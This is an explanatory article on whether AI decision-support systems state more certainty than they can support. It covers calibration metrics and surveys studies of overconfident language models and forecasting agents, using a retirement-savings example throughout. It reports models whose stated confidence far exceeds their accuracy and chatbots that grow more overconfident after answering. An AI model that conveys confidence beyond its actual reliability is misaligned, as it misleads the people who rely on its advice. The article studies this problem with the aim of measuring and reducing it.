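# Explanation honesty in AI decision support: when stated certainty exceeds actual reliability

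## What makes an explanation honest

AI decision support is software that recommends a course of action to a person who makes the final decision. For example, a bank's assistant might suggest a portfolio, or a clinical system might propose a diagnosis. Many of these systems now run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text, and they give reasons for their recommendations. Readers judge how sure to be from those reasons and how they are worded. *Explanation honesty* means that an explanation conveys no more certainty than the system has grounds for. Explanations often lack this honesty because language models almost always take a confident tone, even when they are wrong, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) observed in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*.

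Suppose a client two years from retirement holds most of her savings in shares and asks an assistant whether to cut her holdings. The assistant recommends moving part of the money into bonds because she will soon live off these savings and would have little time to wait out a fall in share prices. It adds that the move "will protect" her savings. The recommendation is sensible, but "will protect" is too strong. Bonds lose value when interest rates rise, inflation erodes the value of both shares and bonds, and the shares she keeps can still fall. The most anyone could promise her is that the move makes a large loss less likely.

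The exchange involves four things that are easy to run together:

- The *action* is what the system recommends or does: here, reduce the shares.
- The *rationale* is the reasons the system gives for the action: her retirement is close and she has little time to recover from a loss.
- The *stated certainty* is how sure the explanation says or sounds that a claim or recommendation is right, whether in a number ("90% likely") or in wording ("will", "may").
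- The *actual reliability* is how often claims or recommendations of that kind turn out right or, where nobody can check the outcome, how well the evidence supports them.

The *explanation* consists of the rationale and the stated certainty. It does not show the client the actual reliability.

*Overstatement* is stated certainty above actual reliability. Suppose that seven in ten clients who followed advice like this reached retirement with their savings intact. A reader takes "will protect" to mean close to 100%, so the explanation overstates the advice's reliability by nearly thirty percentage points. Saying "will probably protect" would close most of the gap without changing the recommended action. The same comparison can be made for each claim separately, because the assistant can be right about the client's short horizon and still overstate what bonds will do for her.

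The definition rules out only overstated certainty. *Calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is stricter, since claims given 80% must be right 80% of the time, no less and no more. An assistant that buries good advice in caveats is badly calibrated and may harm the client, but it does not overstate. A system could therefore comply by hedging everything or saying nothing. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards of truthfulness in AI systems, acknowledges the same problem with its own definitions, all of which are satisfied by a system that has no beliefs and makes no statements. Explanation honesty is therefore a worthwhile requirement only for a system that must also be useful.

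### Accuracy, sincerity, faithfulness and plausibility

Accuracy concerns whether a claim is true. Suppose share prices drop the year after the client sells, her bonds hold their value, and she retires with her savings intact. "Will protect" came true, but the assistant had no grounds for certainty when it wrote that. If it had written "will probably protect", and shares and bonds had then fallen together, her savings would have shrunk but the explanation would still have been honest. *Truthful AI* argues that in some contexts a statement more than 50% likely to be true may be unacceptable if its wording suggests much more confidence than is warranted.

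Sincerity concerns whether the speaker believes the claim. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two football referees who rely on their linesmen to judge offside. One trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time and passes on their call, which happens to be wrong. The other has linesmen who never err, but he believes they have been bribed and overrules a correct report. Both referees are sincere, but both calls are false. The first could have said "almost certainly offside", and the linesmen's 99% record would have supported that degree of certainty. If the second announces his call with the same assurance, he sincerely overstates how reliable it is. Conversely, an adviser who privately doubts a forecast but reads it out as "60% likely" is insincere, yet misleads nobody about the odds if forecasts of that kind come true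 60% of the time.

*Faithfulness* is agreement between the reasons a model gives and the factors that drove its output. If the client's retirement date produced the recommendation, the rationale is faithful, even though "will protect" overstates the certainty. Suppose instead that she mentioned being nervous about the market, and her nervousness produced the recommendation. An explanation that cites her retirement date and says the move "should reduce" the damage from a fall would then have about the right certainty but the wrong reason. An explanation can also overstate certainty about its own reasons. Presenting a rationale as the cause of the recommendation is a claim about the model's workings, and the system may have poor grounds for that claim too.

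*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to its reader, so it varies from reader to reader. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) describe a medical explanation whose technical vocabulary persuades a layperson, while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning. "Will protect" may likewise convince the client but not a bond trader. An honest answer full of ranges and conditions can leave the client unconvinced.

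Much of the research on explainable AI, which aims to make model outputs intelligible to people, concerns the difference between plausibility (whether an explanation is convincing) and faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model reached its answer). *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training makes language models' explanations plausible by default, and that most evaluations also measure plausibility. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a wrong answer can come with a faithful account of the reasoning behind it, and that a convincing account can hide what determined the model's answer. They doubt that a model can report its reasons at all, because it generates the explanation by the same process as the answer and has no separate access to how it produced the answer.

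How faithful an explanation is and how convincing people find it may be related. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used GPT-4o to grade explanations on six aspects, including clarity and sufficiency, and compared these grades with a measure of faithfulness. The correlation was positive on both datasets. However, the paper urges caution because the sample was small, and GPT-4o's grades are only a stand-in for what people find convincing, so the result is weak support for trusting an explanation because it reads well.

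There is also no record against which to check whether an explanation is faithful. A common test deletes or masks the parts of the input that the explanation cites and checks whether the output changes, as it should if the explanation named the real factors. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that altering the input can itself cause a refusal or other odd behaviour, and that a language model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Different tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Overstatement is easier to establish where outcomes are on record, because it only requires comparing what the system wrote with what then happened.

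*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that some authors use "faithfulness" in a second sense, to mean fidelity to the user's input, as when a summary of a fund's prospectus adds nothing to it. Such a summary can still reveal nothing about how the model produced it.

### Two meanings of honesty in language models

Researchers disagree about what "honesty" means for a language model. Some definitions depend on what the system believes. *Truthful AI* defines a system as honest if it believes every statement it makes, and truthful if every statement it makes is true. For Friedl and colleagues, an honest answer is the one to which the system assigns the highest probability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) adds intent, defining a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false and wants the hearer to accept as true. Hallucinations, the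 false details that models produce without knowing they are false, are therefore not lies. The benchmark measures honesty by comparing a model's answer under pressure to misstate something with what it says it believes when asked separately in a neutral setting. It measures accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the facts. Under any of these belief-based definitions, "will protect" is dishonest only if the assistant does not believe that the move will protect the client.

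Other definitions of honesty concern the certainty conveyed to the user. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, asked that an AI system be calibrated and that it express its uncertainty "without misleading human users". *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reduces honesty to calibration, meaning that the confidence a model reports should match the probability that it answers correctly. By this definition, "will protect" is dishonest if the odds fall clearly short of certainty, regardless of what the assistant believed.

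Many documents mix the two. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty as the capacity to state both what the model believes and what is factually accurate, which is hard for a model that believes something false. Li and colleagues collected the competing definitions and settled on self-knowledge (the model recognises what it does and does not know) and self-expression (it faithfully conveys what it knows). In the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic lists the properties side by side. "Truthful" means that Claude sincerely asserts only what it believes, and "calibrated" includes conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. The labels also vary, since *Truthful AI* uses "honest" for what Anthropic calls "truthful".

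The following sections use a certainty-based definition of explanation honesty, which assumes nothing about intent, mainly because a belief-based definition can count an overstatement as honest. Friedl and colleagues imagine a system that reports the weather. Suppose it gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, rain 0.2 and fog 0.2, and answers "The sun is shining!" Their definition counts this answer as honest because sunshine is the system's best guess, but the listener learns nothing of the 40% chance of rain or fog. They chose this definition deliberately because they study plain assertions, and they note that a question about the system's degree of confidence would need a different one. In decision support, though, the omitted uncertainty is often what the reader most needs to know.

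Belief is also hard to establish in a machine. *The MASK Benchmark* cites mounting evidence that models hold beliefs in a meaningful sense, but Friedl and colleagues note that philosophers share no accepted theory of belief and that ascribing it to artificial systems remains controversial. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023), which adopts a belief-based definition, says it can only approximate a model's internal thinking from its outward behaviour. Overstatement does harm whether or not the assistant believes what it says. A client who keeps no reserve because she was told her savings were "protected" is equally exposed in both cases.

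A rule against misreporting beliefs would also be easy to get around. *Truthful AI* describes two ways to do it. A developer could build a system so opaque that nobody can tell what it believes, or a system could come to believe a convenient falsehood and so comply with the rule when it repeats it. The paper's analogy is a company spokesperson who repeats in good faith what her colleagues know to be false. She has not lied, but the company has still told the public something untrue.

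There are objections to leaving belief out. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, observe that a calibrated model can still be dishonest in a certain way, since it could copy the confidence of a well-calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. Askell and colleagues likewise say that imitating a humble expert is not enough. That is right, but comparing a model's stated confidence with its own record catches most such imitation, because models and people do badly at different tasks. GPT-3, the model that Lin and colleagues studied, beat most humans on a computer security quiz but did much worse than they do at multiplying three small numbers. Confidence copied from humans would have been too low for the quiz and too high for the multiplication. Where copied confidence happens to match the model's record, the reader is no worse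 off, and explanation honesty does not rule it out.

*AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) argues that a model would need introspection to express appropriate uncertainty, and that language models lack this on their own. A model can assign almost all its probability to replies containing "I'm not sure", or spread it across several replies that all sound very confident. This is a good reason not to treat hedging words as evidence of a model's internal state, but a weaker argument that models cannot state their reliability. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3, after training on addition and subtraction, gave confidence levels that stayed moderately calibrated on other kinds of arithmetic question. Whether this counts as introspection matters little to a reader deciding how far to trust an answer.

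The choice has a drawback, because in ordinary language calling someone dishonest accuses them of lying. An explanation can overstate certainty even if neither the system nor the firm that showed it to the client lied.

### Three yardsticks for actual reliability

The *success rate* is the share of comparable claims that turned out right. The *model's own uncertainty* shows in its behaviour, for instance in whether it repeats or contradicts a claim when asked the same question many times. The *strength of the evidence* is how well the available facts support a claim, and it has to be used when the outcome is years away or will never be clear.

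A model's own confidence can differ from its success rate. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) describes a hypothetical model that learned from conspiracy channels and is now very sure of something false. Judged by its success rate, the model should hedge, but "I'm really not sure" would misreport its confidence. The paper gives priority to the model's own uncertainty, partly because that is in principle always available, and partly because a model that cannot tell its correct answers from its mistakes could match its success rate only by hedging all of them equally. The priority looks different for someone acting on the advice, because a false claim gives her no good grounds for a decision, however confident the model is. The retirement client's assistant, for example, might write "will protect" every time it is asked, and her own outcome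 is years away, but the evidence already available about bonds and inflation supports only a weaker phrase.

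## Stated confidence compared with how often systems are right

A single answer rarely shows whether a system overstates its confidence, since even well-calibrated forecasts made with 90% confidence should be wrong one time in ten. A fair test needs many answers, each with a stated confidence and a known outcome. Most researchers therefore use quiz questions or events that have already happened, and ask the model to give its confidence as a number.

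### Measuring the gap

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about investments. It states 95% confidence in 60 answers, of which 48 are right, and 70% confidence in the other 40, of which 30 are right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | +15 points |
| 70% | 40 | 30 | 75% | −5 points |
| 85% on average | 100 | 78 | 78% | +7 points |

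A perfectly calibrated assistant would have been right 57 times when it stated 95% confidence and 28 times when it stated 70%. This assistant was right 48 times at 95% and slightly more than 28 times at 70%.

The *signed gap* is mean stated confidence minus accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Here it is 0.85 − 0.78 = +0.07. A positive value means the system overstates its reliability on average. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) use the same measure in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* and call it overconfidence, as psychologists do.

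*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average distance between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width. In each bin, take the difference between mean confidence and the share right, and drop the sign. Then average the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = 0.60 × |0.95 − 0.80| + 0.40 × |0.70 − 0.75| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11

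The *Brier score* needs no bins. For each answer, take the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), square it, and average the results:

Brier score = (48 × 0.05² + 12 × 0.95² + 30 × 0.30² + 10 × 0.70²) ÷ 100 = 0.186

A lower Brier score is better. The twelve wrong answers at 95% make up more than half of the total because squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) note that a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score only by reporting what it believes. They add that a forecaster that is good at telling likely events from unlikely ones can score well and still be overconfident.

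ECE doesn't show whether stated confidence is too high or too low, because it counts 15 points too high the same as 15 points too low. An assistant with identical results but more cautious estimates might state 65% for the 60 answers and 80% for the 40. Its ECE would also be 0.11, but its signed gap would be −0.07. In the signed gap, however, overstatement on some answers cancels understatement on others. A system that overstates by 20 points on half its answers and understates by 20 points on the rest has a signed gap of zero. For a client who has just read "95% sure", the most useful figure is how often answers with that stated confidence were right, which was 80% of the time.

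A calibrated system can also fail to show which of its answers need checking. Suppose an assistant gets 78 out of 100 answers right and gives 78% confidence for every one. Its ECE and signed gap are both zero, but the client learns nothing about which 22 answers are wrong. Another assistant with 78 right answers might give 96% confidence for 50 answers and get 48 right, then give 60% for the other 50 and get 30 right. It is equally well calibrated, but the client now knows which half to check. It also has a better Brier score, 0.139 compared with 0.172. The assistant in the table does worse than either. Its labels of 95% and 70% suggest a large difference in reliability, but the actual shares of right answers are 80% and 75%.

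### Harder questions, wider gaps

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Across six sets of questions, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy varied widely across the sets. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. On school science questions and reading comprehension, where they did very well, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

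Logic puzzles and science questions differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model estimates the age at death and states the probability that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. Official US life tables supply the correct probability. The models' stated probability averaged 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the task got easier, but much less than the true probability did.

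Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. Because of it, any headline figure depends on how many hard questions the researchers included. These models overstated their accuracy by an average of nine points, but they might have been underconfident on an easier mix.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found much larger gaps in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. They used an algorithm to generate yes-or-no reasoning questions that were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data, and asked five models for an answer and a confidence level. All five overestimated their accuracy, by 20 percentage points for o1 and 60 for GPT-3.5, with GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 in between. A 60-point gap means that GPT-3.5, the weakest model, was right at most 40% of the time. That is worse than chance, so the questions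 evidently misled it. These figures show how overconfident models can be on unfamiliar problems, but they are a poor guide to everyday questions.

The five models in the study expressed very similar confidence although their accuracy differed widely, so their stated confidence would not have helped anyone choose between them. For GPT-4o and o1, a drop of 10 points in stated confidence went with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy. A reader who treated "90% sure" as nearly as good as "100% sure" would have trusted the 90% answers far too much.

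Some models did not overestimate their scores on easy financial questions. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models ten multiple-choice questions based on the investing quiz of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States. In one question, an investor with $500 borrows another $500, buys $1,000 of shares and sees the price halve, which leaves nothing after the loan is repaid. In each of 100 runs, each model answered all ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. The researchers rated GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro as rational in every run, while Llama 3 70B overestimated its score every time.

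This is limited evidence against the view that language models always overstate their certainty. The models date from 2023 and 2024. A model that gets all ten questions right cannot overestimate its score, and repeating the same ten questions 100 times shows that the behaviour is stable, but not that it extends to other questions. The quiz tests textbook knowledge, whereas a client usually wants to know whether a recommendation will work.

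GPT-4 judged its quiz score well, but a second test by Bini and colleagues found that it often misjudged the precision of its estimates. They asked models for ranges that should contain the correct answer 90% of the time, for twenty facts such as the height of Mount Everest. Well-chosen ranges would contain about 18 of the 20 answers. The researchers rated Gemini 1.5 Pro as rational in all 100 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 99, GPT-4 in 51 and Llama 3 70B in none.

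### People and models on the same questions

Sun and colleagues also put their questions to people recruited online. The participants got 66% right, about as many as GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, and thought they had got 70% right. They overestimated their accuracy by only four points, compared with 20 or more for every model. The difference between people and models was largest when people felt unsure. Participants put their chance of being right at 50% for about 35% of their answers, and 54% of those answers were right. When they were certain, they were right 81% of the time, which was no better than the models.

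In a study published in *Memory & Cognition* in July 2025, Carnegie Mellon researchers compared how confident people and chatbots were before and after a task. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's account by Bittel, describes trivia questions, predictions of American football games and Academy Award winners, and a game of identifying sketches. Over two years, the researchers tested successive versions of ChatGPT, Gemini (earlier called Bard), and Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku. Both people and chatbots expected to do better than they did.

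After answering, only the people corrected their estimates. Trent Cash, the lead author, described a typical person who predicts 18 right answers, gets 15, and then estimates 16. The chatbots, if anything, became more overconfident. Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14.4. That is the most extreme case in the account, and ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 sketches, about as many as people did. Still, Gemini's result suggests that asking a chatbot to rate its answers afterwards is a weak check on its first estimate.

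People became more overconfident after seeing the models' answers. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues had participants answer a question and state their confidence, then let them revise both. Before revising, some saw the answer of GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, some saw the answer and the model's confidence, and a control group saw neither. Seeing model output raised participants' accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, but it raised their confidence by more. Their overconfidence, about four points at the start, grew by 4.2 points when they saw the answer alone and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence. Showing the model's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer alone.

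Participants who started out less confident than most had the largest increases in both accuracy (11.9 points) and overconfidence (14.1 points) when they saw the model's answer and stated confidence. Even when the model's stated confidence was between 80% and 90%, which is low for these models, its answers made participants more overconfident without improving their accuracy.

Whether this leaves people worse off depends on how they use their confidence. Someone who only has to pick an answer benefits from better accuracy and isn't harmed by overconfidence. But an investor who stakes more money the surer she feels can lose more through oversized bets than she gains from better picks. Sun and colleagues derived this from a theoretical model of investment and did not test it with real stakes.

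### Verbal and token-level confidence

The confidence figures so far are *verbal confidence*, the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. Researchers can also measure confidence from the probabilities the model computes as it writes. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, the probability of that letter is the model's *token-level confidence*.

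In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (May 2026), Karmakar and Chatterjee compared models' stated confidence with how often they were right. They audited small models that anyone can download, with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and used five of them for this comparison. Each model answered 500 questions from each of five tests, under five wordings of the prompt. The hardest test was MMLU-Pro, which has exam questions with ten options each.

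| Model, on MMLU-Pro | Accuracy | ECE, token-level | ECE, verbal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

The models' verbal confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token-level confidence on the same questions. They stated confidence above 80% but answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. The contrast is sharpest for Llama-3.2-3B, whose token probabilities were close to its actual success rate while its stated confidence was much higher. Gemma-3-4B was badly calibrated on both measures, so token probabilities are not always reliable either.

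On the four easier tests, which included judging the sentiment of short texts and sorting news stories by topic, verbal ECE was usually close to token-level ECE or lower. This fits the hard-easy pattern, because verbal confidence stayed high when accuracy fell sharply.

Michael and colleagues made the same comparison for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models and got a different result. Verbal confidence was slightly better calibrated than token-level confidence, and the token probabilities tended to be higher. The most likely reason is that their models reasoned in writing before answering. As Michael and colleagues point out, once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to follow, even if the reasoning was weak. Karmakar and Chatterjee avoided this problem by taking token probabilities from a separate one-token reply. Model size may also matter, since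 GPT-4o and the larger Llama 3.1 model are much larger than the models in the audit.

The audit also shows that a scoring method can easily create or hide a gap between stated confidence and accuracy. On a science test, the researchers asked the models to reason first but scored only the first character of each reply. Measured accuracy fell by 72% to 88% because the replies began with words such as "Let" or "The". When the researchers searched the same replies for the final answer, they recovered 94% of the loss. Comparing stated confidence with the faulty scores would have suggested large overconfidence where little or none existed.

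Token-level ECE also depends on how the answer's probability is calculated. Some researchers use the raw probability of the answer letter, and others rescale it so that the valid letters add up to 100%. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that this choice changed ECE by 0.149 on average, which is more than the ECE in the worked example. For Mistral-7B on one test, ECE was 0.891 with one method and 0.066 with the other. Studies often report either figure under the same name.

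Asking a model for a numerical confidence can fail altogether. On three of the five tests, Mistral-7B almost never gave a confidence that a program could read when the prompt was worded one way. Researchers have to leave such replies out. Michael and colleagues likewise excluded 54 replies with hedges such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring them. These replies were too few to affect the averages, but in them the models expressed doubt in ordinary language, as an adviser would.

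### Underconfident forecasts

Forecasting is closer to investment advice than a quiz is, and FutureSearch, a company that tests AI forecasters, reports some cases of underconfidence there. Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, describes four forecasts by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model early that year. An agent is a model that can carry out a task in several steps, such as searching for evidence before it answers. One question, from October 2025, was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election. The agent noted that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many voters, which gives 1.34 million. It then called that ratio unstable and put the chance at 25%, but more than two million people voted.

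The agent had reason to distrust the ratio, which turned out to be far off. But an unstable ratio could err in either direction, and an estimate slightly above the threshold hardly supports a probability as low as 25%. In another case, the agent identified how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution, cited a precedent, and gave this an 8% chance. The Council adopted one that way the following month. Schwarz concludes that the agent did good research but was too cautious to draw the conclusions it supported.

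The agent's 8% forecast was underconfident in the sense that its own reasoning supported a higher probability of "yes". But an 8% chance of "yes" is also a 92% chance of "no", and a client who plans around the forecast is relying on that high confidence. If such forecasts were often wrong, they would be overstatements in the sense that matters to her, and the detailed reasoning above the number would make them harder to spot.

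These four cases don't establish how often such failures occur, because they come from an audit in which expert forecasters examined 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, a sample chosen for its errors. Schwarz calls the examples rare and says he could not rule out the same behavior in agents built on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one of the four, the agent was clearly confident and wrong. It gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% against the dollar by the end of 2025, but the peso lost about 5%. The forecast devoted seven sourced paragraphs to the case for a fall that large and one bullet point to the election result that prevented it. The study by Michael and colleagues gives better evidence that models sometimes understate their confidence, since nearly all the models it tested did so on easy questions.

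### Newer models

Newer models seem better calibrated, though the comparisons rarely isolate what improved them. Michael and colleagues compared five reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, with six ordinary chat models. On LifeEval, the reasoning models' stated confidence averaged 53.5% against a true probability of 54.2%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037. The chat models' stated confidence averaged 66.5% against 52.8%, with an ECE of 0.150. Stated confidence was 27 points too high for Claude Haiku 3, from 2024, and four points too low for Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025.

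The reasoning models were mostly also newer and larger, and their developers may have trained them differently, for instance by rewarding calibration. Any of these could explain the difference. And o1, a reasoning model, still overstated its accuracy by 20 points on the unfamiliar questions that Sun and colleagues generated. Difficulty is the best-supported explanation for the spread of results, since LifeEval varies it while keeping the rest of the task the same. How researchers ask and score can change a result as much as the choice of model does. Model generation plausibly matters too, but its effect is harder to separate from everything else that changes between releases.

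In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published an independent test that included models released since the middle of that year. It used 287 yes-or-no questions, about half of them on finance and the economy, such as whether a company's earnings or a country's growth would exceed a given figure. The agents had to forecast as if it were 1 July 2026 and could search only material from before that date. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an ECE of 0.058 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.110. Their Brier scores were close, at about 0.173 and 0.181, so two models of nearly equal accuracy can differ clearly in how well their stated probabilities match outcomes. Access to search improved calibration for seven of the eight models that had it. The exception was Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller model whose accuracy improved while its ECE rose from 0.125 to 0.139.

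With only 287 questions, chance accounts for part of these figures. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts were spread evenly over ten bins would still show an ECE of about 0.06 by chance. GPT-6 Astra's result is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, while Claude Opus 5.5's is harder to attribute to chance. But many of the questions depend on the same markets and economies, so chance matters more than it would with 287 independent questions.

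Wang and colleagues report expected calibration error without a direction, so their results also don't show whether Claude Opus 5.5 overstates or understates its certainty. Each forecast is the probability of "yes", so measuring overstatement would first require converting it into confidence in the likelier outcome, with 8% for "yes" counted as 92% for "no". Subtracting outcomes from the unconverted forecasts would show only whether the model leans towards "yes" or "no".

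The newest systems still make confident errors on individual questions. When asked whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend, the models gave probabilities between 72% and 99%, with or without access to search. The film took $43.1 million, less than every published forecast. In the records that Wang and colleagues examined, the models that found lower forecasts treated them as unlikely extremes. The models were repeating the industry's consensus, and further searching only returned more sources that shared it.

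## Stated confidence compared with the model's own uncertainty

Most of the confidence figures so far are numbers that researchers asked models to give. Clients seldom ask for a number. They read that a charge "will" end or a fund "should" recover, and judge from the wording how sure to be. To study this, researchers convert the wording into a number, which they can then compare with how often such claims are right or with the model's own uncertainty.

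### Turning words into numbers

*Decisiveness* is the probability a reader would give a claim based on its wording alone. "This share will certainly double by Friday" is highly decisive, even if it is implausible. Researchers measure decisiveness by asking people or by giving a language model example sentences with scores and having it judge. One of the prompts in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) sets "almost certain" at 0.92, "probably" at 0.69, "about even" at 0.51 and "little chance" at 0.13. A statement without any hedge, such as "The answer is 100", scores 1.0.

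Gani and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, against human ratings. The correlation was 0.88 for 300 short answers containing a standard hedge, but 0.63 for 759 longer texts. The judge is therefore good at scoring a word like "probably" but less reliable on whole passages, the usual form of an explanation.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, object that earlier researchers validated such judges on only 18 stock phrases. They had four models write answers at several levels of confidence and paid people to rate 10,000 of the sentences from 0 to 100, with five raters for each. A small model trained on some of these ratings predicted the average rating of other sentences with a typical error of 7 points, compared with 17 for GPT-5 using an earlier study's judging prompt. The small model had an advantage because its training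 and test ratings came from the same pool of raters.

An average rating also doesn't show how much readers differ. Tao and colleagues discarded all but 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, mostly because they were far from the average for the intended level of confidence. They concede that 30% and 70% would both be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". A gap of a few points between wording and reliability therefore means little for any one reader.

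Refusals are harder still to score. Tao and colleagues told raters to give 0 to a sentence that declines to answer, while Gani and colleagues told their judge to give it the maximum. Both scores are reasonable, since 0 reflects the confidence placed in an answer and the maximum reflects the firmness of the refusal. But an assistant that often refers clients to a human adviser would look hesitant on the first scale and decisive on the second.

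### Asking the same question again

*Intrinsic confidence* is how consistently a model repeats a claim, without contradicting it, when asked many times. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, define it as one minus the share of repeated answers that contradict the claim:

intrinsic confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ all repeated answers)

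Suppose a client asks when the exit charge on her fund ends, and the assistant replies that it ends after five years. A reader would take this wording to express a confidence of 0.95. A researcher then asks the model the same question ten more times. Six answers agree with the first, and four say three or seven years. The model's intrinsic confidence is therefore 1 − 4/10 = 0.60, which is 0.35 lower than its wording suggests. If the assistant had written "probably ends after five years", which a reader would take as 0.69, the gap would have been 0.09.

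Only contradictions count against a claim. "I think it's five years" and "sixty months" both agree with the original answer. This favors vague claims, since hardly any answer would contradict "the charge ends eventually". The result also depends on how much randomness the researcher allows when the model picks its words. With none, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so its intrinsic confidence looks close to 1. Ten answers are also a small sample. If a model contradicts itself 40% of the time in the long run, the share in a set of ten will often fall anywhere between 25% and 55%.

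Yona and colleagues call wording that matches intrinsic confidence *faithful uncertainty*. It is separate from the faithfulness of reasons, and it also differs from calibration, because a model can be consistently wrong. If the charge ends after seven years but the model gives five every time, its intrinsic confidence is 1.0 and its wording expresses a confidence of 0.95. The two almost match, but the client is misinformed. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can remove them. Conversely, if five years is correct but the model gives that answer only six times out of ten, the flat statement is true but conceals the model's uncertainty.

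For a set of similar claims, the average gap between wording and success rate splits into two parts:

decisiveness − share right = (decisiveness − intrinsic confidence) + (intrinsic confidence − share right)

Suppose claims like the one about the exit charge average 0.95 for decisiveness and 0.60 for intrinsic confidence, and half of them are right. The wording then overstates their reliability by 45 points, and a client who acts on the advice bears that risk. Of the 45 points, 35 arise because the wording leaves out the model's uncertainty, and 10 because the model's answers are more consistent than accurate. Wording that matched the model's uncertainty would remove the 35 points but not the other 10.

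### The cMFG score

Yona and colleagues score a response by averaging the absolute gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence across its claims, then subtracting that average from 1. A simple average of these scores over many questions favours models that are usually confident. Suppose a model words 100 answers as certain, but its intrinsic confidence is 1.0 on 90 of them and 0.5 on the other 10. Its average score is still 0.95.

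*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* introduced *conditional mean faithful generation* (cMFG), which corrects for this. It groups answers by intrinsic confidence, averages the scores within each group, and then weights the groups equally. In the example, the confident group scores 1.0 and the doubtful group 0.5, so the result falls from 0.95 to 0.75. If the groups covered the whole confidence range from 0 to 1, a model that always sounded certain would score 0.5.

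Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically have cMFG scores between 0.5 and 0.7. By their formula, a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence can score higher than the 0.5 they give for such a model. If it called every claim "about even", it would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, although its wording would be as uninformative as constant certainty. A score of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a model hedges more when it is less confident. Like expected calibration error (ECE), cMFG does not show whether the wording is too strong or too weak.

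### Hedging instead of withholding

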